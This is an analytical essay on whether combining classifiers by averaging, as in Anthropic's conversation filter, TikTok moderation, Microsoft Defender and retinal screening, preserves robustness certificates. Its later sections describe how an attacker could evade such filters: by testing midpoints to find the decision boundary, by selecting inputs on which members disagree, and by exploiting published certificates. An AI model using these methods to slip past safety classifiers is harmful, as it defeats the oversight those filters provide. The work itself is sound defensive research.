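Companies and hospitals use combined classifiers to filter content, detect malware and screen patients. No published study appears to have measured certified radii for such an ensemble and its members, so nobody knows how often averaging leaves an ensemble in use without a certificate. Developers have published how some of these systems combine their classifiers, and other researchers have measured how often similar models disagree. This evidence limits how common the failure can be.

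### How deployed systems combine classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage filter for dangerous conversations. In the first stage, a small classifier (a probe) that reads the language model's internal activity screens every conversation and passes on the suspicious ones. The second stage takes a weighted average of the raw outputs of a probe and a separate classifier, then compares it with a threshold. When the system ran on real traffic without acting on its decisions, it flagged 0.05% of conversations. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it and found no method that fully worked on all eight of their target questions. This is good evidence that the system resists attacks in practice, but it is not a certificate of robustness.

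With a threshold, the fragile inputs are those whose average score equals the threshold, and they arise in the same way as ties. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.1 lie on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.3 and average to 0.3. If both members' scores are on the same side of the threshold, their average is on that side too.

The two-stage structure is less vulnerable than the cascades that Mangal and colleagues attacked, because the first stage's decision, not a certificate, determines whether the second stage runs. If both stages' decisions stay the same throughout some ball around an input, the system's decision does too, so the weak point is the averaging inside the second stage.

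TikTok also moderates videos in two stages. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that compares new videos with known violations and filters out 97.5% of the traffic, leaving a larger model to judge the rest. In online tests on 12 kinds of violation, automatic actions rose by 41% and precision improved by 19%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router can miss violations, and those videos never reach the larger model.

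The closest thing to a deployed certificate is in Microsoft's Defender antivirus. In late 2018, Microsoft added malware classifiers that it calls monotonic, meaning that adding features to a file can raise the file's malicious score but never lower it. Under the definition of Petrov and colleagues, this amounts to a certificate. If such a classifier already labels a file malicious, the certificate covers every change that only adds features, however large.

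Microsoft combines monotonic classifiers with unconstrained ones by stacking, or training a further model on their outputs, and it states no guarantee for the combination. A simple average shows how the guarantee could be lost. Suppose a monotonic classifier gives a file a malicious score of 0.7 and an unconstrained one gives it 0.8. An attacker adds harmless-looking content that leaves the first score at 0.7 but lowers the second to 0.1. The average falls from 0.75 to 0.4, so a system with a blocking threshold of 0.5 no longer blocks the file. Blocking every file that the monotonic classifier flags would preserve the guarantee, but it would also block every harmless file that the classifier flags by mistake.

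In medicine, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a Google system that has screened more than 600,000 people for eye disease caused by diabetes. It lists a Thai study as using the same system. That study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019), combined the predictions of ten networks and applied thresholds to the resulting confidence. The version used in India may have changed since then. On a sample of 4,537 photographs, the Indian version detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the others. These figures measure accuracy on ordinary photographs, not how much a photograph could change before the system's answer changed.

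Companies may hold unpublished certificates. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the public summaries of approved devices leave out most of what an application may contain. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that certification research remains at a low level of technology readiness, with no clear practices for deployment. Certified ensembles are therefore probably rare in use. None of this evidence concerns perception in vehicles, where the use of certified ensembles remains an open question.

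### Disagreement as an upper bound

Even without certificates, an operator can put an upper bound on how common the failure could be. An average can be less robust than all its members only where the members disagree, so if they disagree on 8% of inputs, the failure can affect at most 8% of inputs.

This bound needs only the members' predicted classes. It holds for averages of scores or of raw outputs, and for filters whose members share the ensemble's threshold. It does not hold for stacking, because a trained combiner can output a different class even when all the members predict the same one.

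The relevant rate is the share of inputs on which at least one member differs from the others. Researchers often report pairwise disagreement instead, which is how often two randomly chosen members differ and can be much lower. If one of N members differs and the rest agree, N − 1 pairs disagree, which is 2/N of all pairs. Any other split produces at least as many disagreeing pairs, so the share of inputs with any disagreement is at most N/2 times the average pairwise rate. For ten members with a pairwise rate of 1%, it could be as high as 5%.

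Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured both kinds of disagreement on medical images. For each combination of five datasets and four network designs, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images with any disagreement varied enormously:

| Images and design | Average error | Any disagreement among 50 models |
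|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ConvNeXt | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Breast ultrasound, EfficientNetB2 | 11.5% | 50% |

The ultrasound test set has only 156 images, so its rate is imprecise. A smaller ensemble drawn from the same 50 models would have an equal or lower rate.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports similarly high rates, with up to about 50% of inputs receiving conflicting predictions from models of similar accuracy. The models differed in ordinary training choices, such as batch size, data order and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

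Neither study aimed to train robust models, so the rates do not transfer directly to certified members. Robust members may well disagree more, because robust training tends to raise error rates and two calibrated models disagree about as often as each one errs. The smoothed CIFAR-10 network that Horváth and colleagues used as a baseline was wrong on 34% of images. If two such networks were calibrated, the bound for their average would be about 34%, far above the 3% to 4% of images on which Petrov and colleagues found uniform reductions.

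If the members share the same gradient bound, an operator who records scores as well as classes can count uniform reductions directly from the score gaps, as Petrov and colleagues did. This count is more precise than the bound on disagreement.

### Ordinary inputs and chosen inputs

An accidental change to an ordinary input changes the ensemble's prediction only if the average is near a decision boundary and the change pushes it across. Such a push is less likely than one might expect from a tiny certified radius, because random changes mostly point in irrelevant directions. In an image with 3,072 colour values, a random change typically moves about 1/55 of its length in any particular direction (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). If the boundary is nearly flat, random noise therefore has to be about 55 times as long as a targeted change to have a similar effect.

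An attacker can remove both protections by choosing the input and the direction of the change. Microsoft describes malware authors who built new versions and tested them offline until one evaded detection. After Microsoft moved its models to the cloud, attackers could still test, but only where Microsoft could watch. An attacker who can submit any mixture of a blocked input and an allowed one can find a point where the filter's decision changes by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Twenty tests locate that point to within a millionth of the original distance between the two inputs.

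Fragility matters when an attacker has to stay close to a particular input, such as a program that must keep working or a video that must stay recognizable. An attacker who can submit anything can use any misclassified input instead. An attacker with many possible starting inputs can pick those on which the ensemble's members disagree. If the vote is nearly tied on one candidate in 1,000, a set of 1,000 independent candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one such input, and a set of 3,000 has a 95% chance. A disagreement rate of 1% on ordinary traffic therefore does not limit the rate among inputs that an attacker selects.

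Publishing certificates could make the selection easier. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker can use a certificate to learn where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. An ensemble that returned its radius with every answer would also reveal which answers were most fragile.

### Why diversity raises exposure

Developers often want ensemble members that differ. Cunningham and colleagues combine a probe with a separate classifier because the two seem to pick up complementary signals, and a research lead at Microsoft calls diversity "really key" to a tamper-resilient system. With diversity, some members can compensate for others' errors, but it also increases the share of inputs on which the members' average can lose its certificate.

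Suppose two members of a two-class ensemble are each wrong on 10% of inputs. If they make the same errors, they never disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of inputs, and if their errors never coincide, on 20%. Training them to make different errors can therefore raise the upper bound from zero to 20% without changing either member's accuracy. Diversity that affects only the runner-up classes, or only the directions in which members are sensitive, does not raise the bound.

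Diversity is also safer when only one model answers at a time. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that ordinary development already produces many models of nearly equal accuracy, through different random seeds, settings and selections of features. After discovering an attack on one model, an operator can switch to another that the attack does not fool. Switching involves no averaging, so if the models had certificates, each model's certificate would still hold while that model was in use. The experiments used mainly decision trees and linear models without robust training. They also showed that an attacker can reconstruct more of the training data when an operator discloses a more varied set of models.

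### Practical checks and their costs

Only certifying the combined classifier gives its actual guarantee, but this can take an enormous amount of computation. Wang and colleagues mention hundreds of millions of new videos a day. Even with 100 million, 2.5 million would reach TikTok's larger model, and smoothing each with 100,000 noisy copies would take 250 billion runs a day. Medical screening handles far fewer images, but an ensemble of ten networks would still need a million runs per image. Using fewer copies would reduce the computation but also the certified radii.

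A certificate also has to cover changes that matter. The retinal system's networks take colour photographs of 779 × 779 pixels, or about 1.8 million colour values. Raising every value by one of 255 steps brightens the photograph so slightly that the change is barely visible, but its Euclidean length is about 5.3. A certified radius of 1, which is large by benchmark standards, would not cover it. The certifier may also be faulty. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports soundness problems in the design and code of earlier certifiers.

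Recording disagreement takes little extra computation, because an averaging ensemble already computes every member's output. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* lists several measures that earlier researchers had used for a single input, including pairwise disagreement and the prediction range, which is the highest member score minus the lowest. The range helps to distinguish two kinds of tie. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 average to the threshold, and so do scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Smooth members already have small certificates in the first case, so averaging loses little, but in the second it may destroy two large certificates. When members agree, the ensemble is guaranteed only the smallest of their radii, so agreement is less informative if the members have no certificates and those radii are unknown.

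Abstaining when members disagree avoids the inputs on which averaging can do this damage. Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles of two, five and ten models that answered only when unanimous. Their answers were more often right but covered fewer cases, and on chest X-rays some errors remained because all the models made them. Someone also has to handle the unanswered cases. The retinal system in India has a similar drawback, though it abstains because of poor image quality rather than disagreement. It declined to grade 20.9% of photographs, compared with 13.1% for human graders, and patients over 60 were about twice as likely as younger ones to have an ungradable photograph.

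*SIRF* (2026) describes a less drastic form of abstention, which had been running for months in a system that restricts risky users. A second model reviews the cases that a first one has flagged. It automatically escalates about 10% of them, releases those it confidently considers harmless, and leaves the uncertain ones under the original restrictions. In any such design, an attacker only needs to make the models disagree if uncertain cases go through, but disagreement harms legitimate users if the system blocks those cases.

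Voting on labels preserves at least the smallest certified radius among the members, but only if every member has a certificate, and none of the deployed systems above reports one for each member. Voting also works poorly with few members. When two equally weighted members disagree, the vote is tied, so a content filter needs a rule to block either whatever one member flags or only what both flag. If each member flags 0.05% of harmless traffic, the first rule could block up to 0.1% of it. The second never blocks more than 0.05%, but an attacker has to fool only one member.
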